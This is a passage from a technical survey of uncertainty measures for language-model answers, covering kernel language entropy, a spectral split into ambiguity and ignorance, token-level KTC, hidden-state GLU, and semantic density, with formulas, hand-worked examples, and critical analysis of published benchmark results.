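| BioASQ | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.03 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.03 |
| SVAMP | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |

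Heat-kernel KLE beats SE by 0.09 on average for Llama and by 0.04 for Falcon. The gains are largest on SVAMP, where adding the SE kernel in $K_{\mathrm{FULL}}$ removes most of the gain. But with Falcon on Natural Questions, the heat kernel scores 0.76 against 0.78 for SE, and on TriviaQA its lead of 0.01 is well inside the error bars. With Llama, P(True) comes within 0.02 of heat-kernel KLE on four of the five datasets and needs no pairwise comparison of answers.

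Nikitin and colleagues put more weight on the win rates than on these error bars because, in their view, the bars mostly reflect the model and dataset. That is reasonable. Every method was tested on the same questions, so the difference between two methods' scores is usually less noisy than either score alone. But they don't report error bars for the differences, so it is hard to tell which small leads are real.

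### Cost and interpretability

Nguyen and colleagues, who propose a rival measure, argue that KLE is impractical at scale because it takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, compared with $n^2$ for SE. *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* also gives $O(n^3)$ for computing the eigenvalues, but describes a faster approximation that uses only $m$ of the matrix's columns and takes on the order of $m^2n$ operations.

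The cubic term depends on $n$, the number of answers to one question, which is usually ten. Nikitin and colleagues reply that the matrix arithmetic is negligible next to running the language model and the classifier. This is right for ten answers, because the arithmetic takes some thousands of elementary operations, while a single pass through the classifier takes billions. The arithmetic grows only linearly with the number of questions. The cubic term could matter for someone who drew thousands of answers per question, but the millions of classifier passes would then take far more computation.

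KLE's extra computation over SE is mainly in the classifier. With ten answers, KLE classifies all 45 pairs in both directions, which takes 90 passes. SE's greedy clustering checks each new answer against only one member of each cluster. This takes 18 passes if all ten answers agree, and approaches 90 only when nearly every answer opens a new cluster. For a model that is usually consistent, KLE could need several times as many classifier passes as SE.

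Running the NLI classifier takes substantial time. Dentan and colleagues report that NLI models can take longer to run than the language model took to write its output, although they are discussing methods that check individual claims. Hoche and colleagues treat the pairwise passes as the bottleneck and instead use an encoder that reads each answer once, so ten answers take ten passes. The similarities are inner products of the embeddings. A matrix of inner products is already a kernel, so its entropy could be computed without the heat-kernel step. Nikitin and colleagues mention kernels on embeddings as future work.

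Nguyen and colleagues also criticize the heat and Matérn kernels for making the score hard to interpret and possibly losing information. They have a good case on interpretation. A DSE of 0.56 for four answers means that they split three to one, which anyone can check by reading them. A heat-kernel KLE of 0.15 can mean that ten answers agree completely, and 0.75 can mean that four answers do, so a reader needs to know $t$ and $n$ to interpret the score. Most intermediate scores don't correspond to any grouping of the answers.

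The charge of lost information is less convincing, at least for the heat kernel. The exponential is reversible, because taking the logarithm of $e^{-tL}$ and dividing by $-t$ gives back $L$. Information is lost before that step, when the classifier's probabilities become three labels, and after it, when the whole matrix becomes one number, as happens in every question-level score. Nguyen and colleagues support their complaint with experiments in which the heat-kernel version did worse than plain DSE, but those experiments also changed the models and the answers, so they can't show that the kernel is to blame.

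## Von Neumann entropy for separating ambiguous questions from missing knowledge, and for scoring a single answer

KLE gives each question one number, which doesn't show why the answers differ. A model might answer "Where was the meeting?" with "Paris" half the time and "Oslo" half the time because there were two meetings, one in each city, or because it doesn't know and is guessing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an ambiguous question calls for asking the user what they meant, while missing knowledge calls for looking the fact up or declining to answer.

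These causes are usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question and would remain even with a better model, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. The standard way to separate them is to train several models on the same task, then count disagreement between the models as epistemic and the spread within each model as aleatoric. A deployed language model is a single model, so the disagreement term is always zero and the calculation labels all the uncertainty aleatoric, even when it comes from missing knowledge.

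*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) varies the question instead of the model, an idea taken from a 2024 method called input clarification ensembling. A helper model writes several more precise versions of the question, called clarifications. For "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" these could be "Which team…" and "Which player…". This reverses the roles of the two terms, so disagreement between the answers to different clarifications counts as aleatoric, and the spread that remains among the answers to one clarification counts as epistemic.

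### Splitting the entropy

The target model answers each of $n$ clarifications $m$ times. A text encoder turns the $nm$ answers into embeddings, and a kernel computes the similarity of two embeddings from the distance $d$ between them. Walha and colleagues use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, usually written $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

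Let $\Sigma_i$ be the covariance matrix of the answers to clarification $i$, in the sense used for KLE, and let $H$ be the von Neumann entropy. Every clarification contributes $m$ answers, so the covariance matrix of the pooled answers is the plain average $\bar\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i\Sigma_i$. The total then splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar\Sigma)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\Sigma_i)}_{\text{within clarifications: ignorance}}+\underbrace{H(\bar\Sigma)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\Sigma_i)}_{\text{between clarifications: ambiguity}}.$$

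The equation holds by definition, since the last term is the total minus the middle term. The split is usable because von Neumann entropy is concave, so the ambiguity term is never negative. That term is zero only if all the $\Sigma_i$ are equal, and it can't exceed $\log n$. Variance splits the same way, into the average variance within groups and the variance between the group means. Walha and colleagues prove the result for any concave measure of spread. Using Shannon entropy over meaning clusters as that measure gives input clarification ensembling.

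The entropies are computed from the eigenvalues of similarity matrices, as in KLE. The computation uses $n$ matrices of size $m\times m$, each divided by $m$, and one matrix of size $nm\times nm$, divided by $nm$.

### Two clarifications by hand

Suppose "Where was the meeting?" has the clarifications "Where was the March meeting?" and "Where was the June meeting?". The model answers "Paris" twice to the March version and "Oslo" twice to the June version. Each small matrix is

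$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1 and 0, so its entropy is 0. The pooled matrix, with "Paris" and "Oslo" at similarity 0, is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and its entropy is $\log 2\approx 0.69$, all of which is ambiguity. If the June answers had been "near Paris", with similarity 0.8 to "Paris", the nonzero eigenvalues would be 0.9 and 0.1 and the ambiguity only 0.33.

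Other patterns of answers give different splits:

| Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Total | Ignorance | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Paris | Oslo, Oslo | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Paris, Oslo | Paris, Oslo | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Paris, Paris | Paris, Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KLE would give the first two rows the same score.

### Results and cost

Walha and colleagues tested the ambiguity term on 200 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators marked which questions are ambiguous, and on AmbigInst, a synthetic set of ambiguous and unambiguous instructions. GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarifications per input. The target models were Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick, and each gave ten answers per clarification at temperature 0.5. The AUROC here is the probability that a random ambiguous input scores higher than a random unambiguous one:

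| Score | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| KLE | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Predictive kernel entropy (embeddings, no clarifications) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Input clarification ensembling, ambiguity term | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Spectral split, ambiguity term | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

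On AmbigQA, SE and KLE are at chance, probably because a model asked an ambiguous question tends to settle on one reading and repeat it. More samples hardly help. With Phi-4 and 57 answers per question, the average number that the spectral method used, SE reached an AUROC of 0.55 and KLE 0.52. The spectral split's gain over input clarification ensembling is harder to judge. With 200 questions, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.65 is roughly 0.04, and the spectral split leads by 0.06 for Phi-4 and 0.01 for Llama 4. Among three Qwen-3 models on AmbigQA, it led by 0.01 and 0.04 on two and trailed by less than 0.01 on the third.

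The leads on AmbigInst are much larger, but Walha and colleagues changed the kernel for that dataset from $\gamma=1$ to $\gamma=100$. Nearly half of its tasks ask for a list in sorted order, and lists like "Apple, Book, Pen" and "Pen, Book, Apple" have similar embeddings. About 60% of the distances between answers are below 0.4. At a distance of 0.4, the similarity is 0.85 with $\gamma=1$ and about one in ten million with $\gamma=100$. So this graded measure gets its best results with a kernel that behaves almost like a hard partition.

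They also tested the total on predicting whether an answer is wrong, with 300 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It had the highest AUROC in three of four cases. In the fourth, Phi-4 on Natural Questions, KLE scored 0.83 and the total scored 0.82. Averaged over the four cases, the total beat KLE by 0.05 but input clarification ensembling by only 0.01. Both clarification methods sampled ten answers to each of five paraphrases, while KLE used ten answers in all, so most of the gain over KLE seems to come from rewording the question and sampling more.

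The method needs $n\times m$ answers. On AmbigQA with Phi-4, it took 32 seconds per question, compared with 4 for SE, 6 for KLE and 140 for input clarification ensembling. But it scales better than KLE, which took 188 seconds with 57 answers because of its pairwise NLI passes.

### How ignorance leaks into the ambiguity term

The split assumes that answers vary between clarifications only because the clarifications mean different things. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, prove that this assumption can fail in either direction. Suppose the two versions are paraphrases, "Where was the meeting?" and "Where did the meeting take place?", and the model answers "Paris" to one and "Oslo" to the other because it is sensitive to wording. As in the first row of the table, the ambiguity score is 0.69, even though the question has one meaning. Suppose instead that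 there were two meetings, but the model knows about neither and guesses "Paris" each time. As in the third row, the score then shows no ambiguity, even though the question has two meanings.

Small samples also bias the ambiguity score upward. Suppose a model knows nothing and gives 50 unrelated answers to five paraphrases, ten to each. The pooled entropy is $\log 50$, or 3.91, and the entropy within each paraphrase is $\log 10$, or 2.30. The difference is 1.61, or $\log 5$, the highest ambiguity score that five versions allow. With unlimited samples it would shrink to zero. Small samples underestimate entropy, as McCabe and colleagues found for DSE, and the terms within paraphrases underestimate it by more because each uses a fifth as many answers as the pooled term. Real embeddings are never wholly dissimilar, which reduces the bias at $\gamma=1$ but hardly at $\gamma=100$.

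Nahum and colleagues conclude that detecting ambiguity doesn't require the answers. They cluster the clarifications by meaning and take the entropy of those clusters, without querying the target model. This entropy equals the ambiguity term if each reading has a single answer that no other reading shares, as in the first row, where two readings give $\log 2$. Over three benchmarks (AmbigQA, questions about images, and requests for database queries), their method averaged an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for scoring by answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Both AUROCs are low, so the reduced computation is a better reason to use the method than its accuracy.

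It is unclear how much of the spectral result is due to GPT-4o. Walha and colleagues' prompt lets GPT-4o reply that a question needs no clarification. The question then has only one version and no spread between versions, so its ambiguity score should be 0 whatever the target model answers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) reused the split on the same question subsets, but had models of 4 to 9 billion parameters write their own clarifications, five per question. The ambiguity term detected labeled ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63.

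In Azizi's tests, the ignorance term was slightly better than the total at predicting whether the right answer was missing from all 50 samples. Over four random splits of the data, it beat the total in 15 of 17 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.012 on average. The gain is consistent but small for 50 answers per question. The term also includes variation that doesn't come from ignorance. For example, a model will vary its answers to "Name a French city" even though the question is neither ambiguous nor beyond its knowledge. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) therefore treats the randomness of sampling as a third source of uncertainty, alongside ambiguity and missing knowledge.

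### Candidate words instead of sampled answers

Sampling dozens of answers is too slow for checking a model's output as it appears. Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC), by Dentan and colleagues, scores each claim in an answer using only the answer itself and the probabilities the model computed while writing it. In their example, a model writes that something costs $1,699. After "$1," it gave high probability to both "699" and "499", which contradict each other. After the price, it split its probability between "an" and "the", which makes no factual difference. The plain entropy of the candidate words counts both kinds of split equally.

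(Dentan and colleagues call the split between wordings aleatoric and the split between facts epistemic. Their aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a harmless variety of phrasing, not the ambiguity of a question.)

An NLI model could judge which candidates contradict each other, but KTC uses word statistics from Wikipedia. For each token, Dentan and colleagues list the few tokens, usually three to five, that most often stand directly before or after it. If $N(a)$ and $N(b)$ are the lists for candidates $a$ and $b$, their compatibility is

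$$w_{ab}=1-\frac{|N(a)\cap N(b)|}{\min(|N(a)|,|N(b)|)},$$

or 1 if one token is the beginning of the other. Prices appear in the same surroundings as other prices, so "699" and "499" get a low value. This is the reverse of how one would use an embedding, where similar surroundings usually count as similar meaning.

The 24 most likely candidates form a graph with these weights, which gives a heat kernel $\kappa$ as in KLE. The diagonal matrix $\Pi$ holds the candidates' probabilities. A token's score is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix $\Pi^{1/2}\kappa\,\Pi^{1/2}$ after it is divided by its trace, and a claim's score is the product of its tokens' scores.

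Suppose "699" and "499" have probability ½ each and the other 22 candidates have almost none. At a heat-kernel time of 0.3, the entropy is 0.69 if all 24 candidates contradict each other and 0.05 if they are all compatible. If only "699" and "499" contradict each other, it is 0.08, because heat flows between them through the other 22. So a contradiction between the two most likely words raises the entropy much only if the unlikely candidates contradict them too. That is plausible after "$1,", where most candidates are numbers, but less certain in other contexts.

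In a test, 100 pairs of synonyms had an average compatibility of 0.86, and 100 pairs of related but incompatible words, such as "France" and "Germany", averaged 0.57. Pairs of different months scored 0.24, which is correctly low, but pairs of different animals scored 0.83, almost the same as synonyms.

Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on 9,359 claims from 698 hand-annotated answers by 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish. Their strongest competitor, CCP, compares candidate tokens with an NLI model:

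| | KTC | CCP | Entropy of candidate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC, hand-annotated answers | 0.680 | 0.691 | 0.673 |
| Best precision-recall area up to 20% recall, same answers | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Best AUROC, 4,673 automatically labeled answers | 0.752 | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| Best precision-recall area up to 20% recall, same answers | 0.935 | 0.937 | 0.888 |

The second and fourth rows show how many of the most suspicious claims are false. On this measure, KTC clearly beats CCP on the answers that Dentan and colleagues also used to choose KTC's settings, but its lead disappears on the larger set. They attribute this to noise in the automatic labels, which may be right. KTC beats plain token entropy on both sets, so the word statistics add something. Running on an ordinary processor, KTC adds only 6% to the time the model takes to write its answer, while CCP adds at least 40% even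 on a graphics card.

KTC never compares whole answers, which limits what it can detect. "On 1 October 1998" and "In October 1998" differ from the first word, and the Wikipedia lists for "On" and "In" don't show that the answers agree. Once the model has written a wrong word, the later words may follow from it with near certainty and get low scores. KTC is also a white-box measure.

### Hidden states along one answer

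Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, instead examine a language model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for every token the model writes. They propose that these vectors stay close to a few directions when the model retrieves a fact it has learned, and scatter when it doesn't have the fact and produces something plausible.

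The input is one answer, written by always taking the likeliest token. Its $T$ hidden states in one layer form the rows of a matrix $\mathbf H$, and the Gram matrix $K=\mathbf H\mathbf H^\top$ holds the inner products of every pair. This is a kernel over the words of one answer, where KLE's is over several answers. (EigenScore also uses hidden states, but compares them across sampled answers.) Instead of the von Neumann entropy they take the Rényi entropy of order 2:

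$$S_2(K)=-\log\sum_i\tilde\lambda_i^2=-\log\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}{(\mathrm{Tr}\,K)^2},$$

where $\tilde\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to 1. Squaring and adding the entries is enough, so nobody has to compute eigenvalues. For the similarity table of set A, the squared entries add up to 8.56 and the squared trace is 16, which gives 0.63, against a von Neumann entropy of 0.79.

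Global-Local Uncertainty (GLU) normalizes $S_2$ for answer length and averages it over all layers to get a number $\tilde S$ between 0 and 1. The GLU score is $(1+\tilde S)$ times a token-level uncertainty computed from the model's output scores at its most uncertain tokens.

Medina and colleagues present GLU as a way to catch wrong answers in which the model was confident about every token. But the factor $1+\tilde S$ can at most double the token-level uncertainty, so an answer that starts at 0.1 can reach only 0.2, and it still ranks below any answer that starts at 0.3.

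Across three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and six datasets, GLU had the highest average AUROC, 0.676. The average log-probability of the same answer's tokens had 0.655, and P(True) had 0.654. GLU was best or tied for best in nine of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Medina and colleagues attribute GLU's performance to combining the two signals, not to the choice of token-level score, but one of their own variants is evidence against this. Multiplying the geometric factor into the token-level score of an older method, LogTokU, gave an average AUROC of 0.574, the same as LogTokU alone. Much of GLU's gain over LogTokU may therefore come from its different token-level score.

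GLU needs no extra samples or second model, but it needs the hidden states of every layer, which in practice restricts it to models with open weights. It measures the spread between the words of one text, so it cannot detect that a second sample would have given a different answer. An answer that covers several topics could also scatter its hidden states without being wrong. On long-form answers, GLU's AUROC was 0.50, 0.36 and 0.65 for the three models.

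## Semantic density: a confidence score for one answer

SE and KLE score a whole question, so they can't show that "Paris" has more support than "Oslo" in set A. Semantic density (SD) scores one answer at a time. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) defines it as the average similarity between that answer and a set of reference answers from the same model, weighted toward the references the model was more likely to produce. SD is a confidence score, so unlike with SE and KLE, a high value means the answer is probably right.

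### One score per question or one per answer

Qiu and Miikkulainen give an example with four answers to a question about whom Mary lived with. Two name her mother and sisters, a third has her living alone, and the fourth is "Cats". A question-level score shows that the model is unsure, which helps in deciding whether to answer, but it gives no reason to prefer the two answers that agree over "Cats".

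Some researchers call a score for the whole distribution of answers *uncertainty* and a score for a single answer *confidence*. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the distinction with the example of France's capital. Uncertainty depends on how the model spreads its probability over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and other answers, while confidence in "Paris" is the probability of Paris alone.

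With a hard partition, the two are closely related. The natural confidence score for an answer is the probability of its cluster, and SE is an average over these scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\log p\big(C(s_i)\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{\tilde P(s_i\mid x)}{\sum_j\tilde P(s_j\mid x)},$$

where $C(s_i)$ is the cluster that contains answer $s_i$. The average removes exactly the information that one would need to choose between the answers.

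A single answer can be scored without graded similarity. *The First Token Knows* (2026) clusters the greedy answer (the one a model writes by always taking the most likely next token) together with ten samples, and uses the share of samples in the greedy answer's cluster as a confidence score. In set A, where two of the four samples are in the Paris cluster, that share would be 0.5 for "Paris" and 0.25 for "Oslo". SD differs from SE both in scoring single answers and in grading similarity, so when SD does better, it is hard to tell which change is responsible.

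### Density estimation over answers

Kernel density estimation is a standard way to estimate a probability distribution from a sample of points. It puts a small bump, called a kernel, on each point and averages the bumps, so the estimate is high where many points lie close together. This kind of kernel doesn't have to meet the eigenvalue condition that KLE needs. Qiu and Miikkulainen apply the idea to meanings. An answer close in meaning to many probable answers should be more trustworthy than one far from them.

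A direct translation weights each distinct reference answer by how often it came up in sampling. Estimating those frequencies well takes many samples, each of which requires running the language model. But the model has already computed the probability of everything it wrote, so Qiu and Miikkulainen use that instead. For references $y_1,\dots,y_M$ with likelihoods $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the semantic density of an answer $y$ is

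$$\mathrm{SD}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,K(y,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i},$$

where $K(y,y_i)$ is the similarity of $y$ to reference $i$. Each reference appears only once. If duplicates stayed in, a likely answer would count for too much, because it would come up more often and also have a larger weight each time.

Qiu and Miikkulainen replace random sampling with diverse beam search to avoid generating duplicate answers. Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. The diverse version splits them into groups and penalizes a group for choosing a token that an earlier group chose at the same position. Qiu and Miikkulainen use one answer per group, so the first reference is the greedy answer and the penalty encourages later ones to differ from it.

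This procedure produces alternatives even when the model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer. If that answer is "Paris", the references may still include "Oslo", and the density of "Paris" stays high only because "Oslo" has a small weight. The weights therefore matter more than with random samples, which already reflect the model's probabilities.

The weights are length-normalized likelihoods, as in SE, which narrows the gaps between answers. Suppose two answers of four tokens differ only in their last token, which has probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Their raw likelihoods differ by a factor of 9, but the geometric means of their token probabilities differ by a factor of 1.7.

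In their experiments, Qiu and Miikkulainen also rescale the token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which has the opposite effect. This usually means raising the probabilities to the tenth power and renormalizing them. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the only two candidate tokens would become 0.98 and 0.02. If these tokens were the whole answers "Paris" and "Oslo", their densities would be 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. The published results use only this temperature, so they don't show how much of SD's performance depends on it.

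### From a bump to entailment probabilities

The kernel needs a distance between answers. Qiu and Miikkulainen start from an idealized encoder that reads each answer together with its question and gives it a vector of length ½. Equivalent answers get the same vector, unrelated answers get perpendicular vectors $\sqrt2/2$ (about 0.71) apart, and contradictory answers get opposite vectors at distance 1.

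They then use the Epanechnikov kernel, which under some standard assumptions gives the smallest average squared error in density estimation. For a distance $d$ between two vectors of dimension $D$, it is

$$\frac{\Gamma(2+D/2)}{\pi^{D/2}}\,(1-d^2)\ \text{ if } d\le 1,\quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The constant in front makes the estimate integrate to 1, as a probability density must. It is 0.75 in one dimension and more than $10^{600}$ for an embedding with 768 dimensions, so scores from encoders of different sizes would not be comparable. Qiu and Miikkulainen drop it. What remains is $1-d^2$, which is 1 for equivalent answers, ½ for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones.

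In practice they use no encoder, because they doubt that current ones measure similarity well enough. They get the distance from an NLI model, DeBERTa-large-MNLI, which returns probabilities $p_e$, $p_n$ and $p_c$ for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Each label stands for one of the three distances above, so the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb E[d^2]=0\cdot p_e+\tfrac12\,p_n+1\cdot p_c=p_c+\tfrac12p_n.$$

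The three probabilities add up to 1, and the kernel becomes

$$K=1-p_c-\tfrac12p_n=p_e+\tfrac12p_n.$$

SD is a likelihood-weighted average of NLI similarities. It assigns the three NLI labels the same values as KLE's edge weights do, but it uses the classifier's probabilities for all three, while KLE by default uses only the most likely label. Qiu and Miikkulainen average the probabilities over the two NLI directions.

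The formula treats the classifier's uncertainty about a label as a degree of similarity. $K$ is ½ when the classifier gives a probability of 1 to two answers being unrelated. It is also ½ when the classifier gives entailment and contradiction a probability of ½ each, even though the answers in that case either mean the same thing or contradict each other.

### Three answers scored by hand

Suppose the references for "Where was the meeting?" are "Paris", "near Paris" and "Oslo", with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The similarities are the same as in set A:

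| Answer scored | Similarity to "Paris" (0.5) | to "near Paris" (0.2) | to "Oslo" (0.3) | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.66 |
| near Paris | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For "Paris", the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.66. A strict hard partition puts each answer in its own cluster, so "Oslo" (0.3) ranks above "near Paris" (0.2). Graded similarity reverses that order, because most of the probability of "Paris" also counts toward "near Paris".

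Each answer here is also one of its own references, which Qiu and Miikkulainen allow and also do in their experiments. Oslo's density of 0.30 comes entirely from its similarity to itself. Without these self-comparisons, "Paris" would have a density of 0.32, "near Paris" 0.50 and "Oslo" 0, so the most likely answer would no longer rank first.

Giving neutral pairs half credit can also raise the score of an answer that makes no claim. If the NLI model rates "I don't know" as neutral to all three references, the answer's density is 0.50, well above that of "Oslo". Qiu and Miikkulainen present the fixed range from 0 to 1 as an advantage because users can set one threshold for every question, but any threshold below 0.50 would accept such an answer.

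### Three contradictory answers do not fit the idealized space

In the idealized space, contradictory answers have opposite vectors. "Rome" and "Oslo" both contradict "Paris", so each has the opposite of the Paris vector. They therefore have the same vector, which makes them equivalent, although they contradict each other. No encoder can meet the requirements for all three cities.

The best option is to spread the vectors out evenly. Three vectors of length ½ can all be at a squared distance of ¾ from each other, which gives a kernel value of 0.25 instead of 0. For ten mutually contradictory answers, the largest squared distance that all pairs can share is 5/9, which gives a kernel value of 0.44. As the number of answers grows, the kernel value approaches ½, the value for unrelated answers. So when a model names many different cities, the space would barely distinguish contradictory answers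 from unrelated ones.

The NLI version avoids the problem because it never constructs the vectors. It needs only a number between 0 and 1 for each pair, and a weighted average of such numbers can always be computed, even if no set of vectors could produce them. SD can therefore use inconsistent judgements directly, whereas KLE needs a matrix without negative eigenvalues and so requires the heat-kernel step.

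The price is that SD loses its justification as a density. Even in the idealized space, however, the justification was weak. For vectors of length ½, the kernel $1-d^2$ equals $\tfrac12+2\,v\cdot v_i$, where $v\cdot v_i$ is the inner product of the vectors. Averaging over the references gives

$$\mathrm{SD}(y\mid x)=\tfrac12+2\,v\cdot\bar v,$$

where $v$ is the vector of the scored answer and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the reference vectors. The bump is so wide that it covers the whole space, so the references affect the score only through their average. An ordinary density estimate uses narrower bumps and can have several peaks, one for each group of similar answers. SD has one peak at most. If a model splits its probability equally between two contradictory answers, $\bar v$ is 0 and every possible answer, including an irrelevant one, has a density of ½.

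### The original experiments

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested SD on seven base models from 2023 and 2024, namely Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), Mistral 7B and two larger Mixtral models. They used 990 to 1,800 questions from each of CoQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ (science questions). For each question they generated ten references and scored every distinct one. Other researchers usually score a single low-temperature answer per question.

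The competitors were SE, P(True), two versions of entropy over strings, the length-normalized likelihood of the answer itself, and the degree score (Deg) from Lin and colleagues. Deg is the unweighted average of an answer's entailment probabilities with all the references. It thus differs from SD in having no likelihood weights and no half credit for neutral pairs. Averaging the published AUROCs over the seven models gives:

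| | SD | Deg | Likelihood of the answer | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| SciQ | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

SD had the best AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, counting one tie with the answer's likelihood. Its lead over Deg was about 0.05 on three of the question sets but never exceeded 0.01 on Natural Questions. A paired *t*-test over the 28 combinations gave *p*-values below one in a million against every competitor. However, the test treats the combinations as independent, and they share four question sets and several closely related models.

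Scoring several answers per question puts SE at a disadvantage, regardless of how well it works on beam-search references, because it gives all answers to a question the same score, even when some are right and others wrong. To remove this disadvantage, Qiu and Miikkulainen ran a second experiment in which they computed AUROC separately for each beam-search group, so that a question contributed at most one answer at a time. SD still did consistently better than the other methods, and it did about as well on the greedy answers as on the most diverse ones.

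Deg scored higher than SD in the two remaining combinations, 0.795 to 0.738 with Llama 3 8B on CoQA and 0.691 to 0.676 with Llama 2 70B on Natural Questions. Qiu and Miikkulainen attribute this to badly calibrated likelihoods, which hurt SD but don't affect Deg. Their results partly support this explanation, since the answer's likelihood had a lower AUROC in both cases than with any of the other six models. But on CoQA, Deg scored only 0.72 to 0.74 with the other six models. Bad likelihoods can't explain its higher score with Llama 3 8B, because Deg doesn't use them.

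They also reduced the number of references from ten to one, and AUROC fell only slightly as long as at least four remained. With four references, SD needs four runs of the language model and eight passes through the classifier, compared with ten runs and 90 passes for KLE with ten answers.

An answer was labeled right if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer was above 0.3, the rule that Kuhn and colleagues used. ROUGE-L measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The threshold is lenient. If the correct answer is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "2 October 1998" shares two of its three words, scores 0.67 and counts as right.

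Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore varied the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0. SD did best overall at every level, and its AUROC generally rose with the threshold, while that of most other measures fell. They take this as a sign that a more accurate check of correctness would increase SD's lead. They may be right, but a high threshold also penalizes differences in wording. At 0.7, "in Paris" no longer counts as right when the reference answer is "Paris". SD's rise could partly reflect that a model's most likely wording is often also the shortest and most standard.

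In a further test, the models summarized 500 documents from DUC-2004, a summarization benchmark, in one sentence each. SD had the best AUROC for six of the seven models; the exception was Llama 2 70B, where it scored 0.552 against 0.579 for SE. Qiu and Miikkulainen conclude that SD generalizes well, but the scores are between 0.55 and 0.68, and SD led Deg by at most 0.02. These results are too close to chance for SD to be much use in filtering summaries.

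### Without token probabilities

SD, like SE, is a white-box measure because it needs the probability of every token in the references. When these probabilities are not available, Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest using the frequency-based version, which weights each distinct answer by its share of the samples. This equals a plain average over all the samples, duplicates included. For the four samples of set A, it gives 0.70 for "Paris", 0.65 for "near Paris" and 0.25 for "Oslo".

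Qiu and Miikkulainen say this version takes more computation, because it needs enough samples for the frequencies to be reliable. But apart from the half credit for neutral pairs, it is the same as the degree score, which came close to SD in their experiments with only ten references. Those references came from beam search, where each distinct answer counts once regardless of its probability. Random samples would suit the frequency version better, so giving up token probabilities may reduce performance only slightly.

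### Later tests and objections

*Independent results on newer models are less favorable.* Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 16 methods on models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. Their AUROCs on TriviaQA include:

| | SD | SE | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
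| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.809 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

SD was slightly behind SE and Deg on all four models, whereas in the original paper it led SE by 0.17 on average on the same question set. The four models are much smaller than most of those in the original test, which may explain part of the difference. SD trailed Deg most on the two Llama models, where the answer's own likelihood had an AUROC of only about 0.6, which fits the explanation that bad likelihoods hurt SD. On grade-school arithmetic problems, SD ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 across the four models, so it was often no better than chance.

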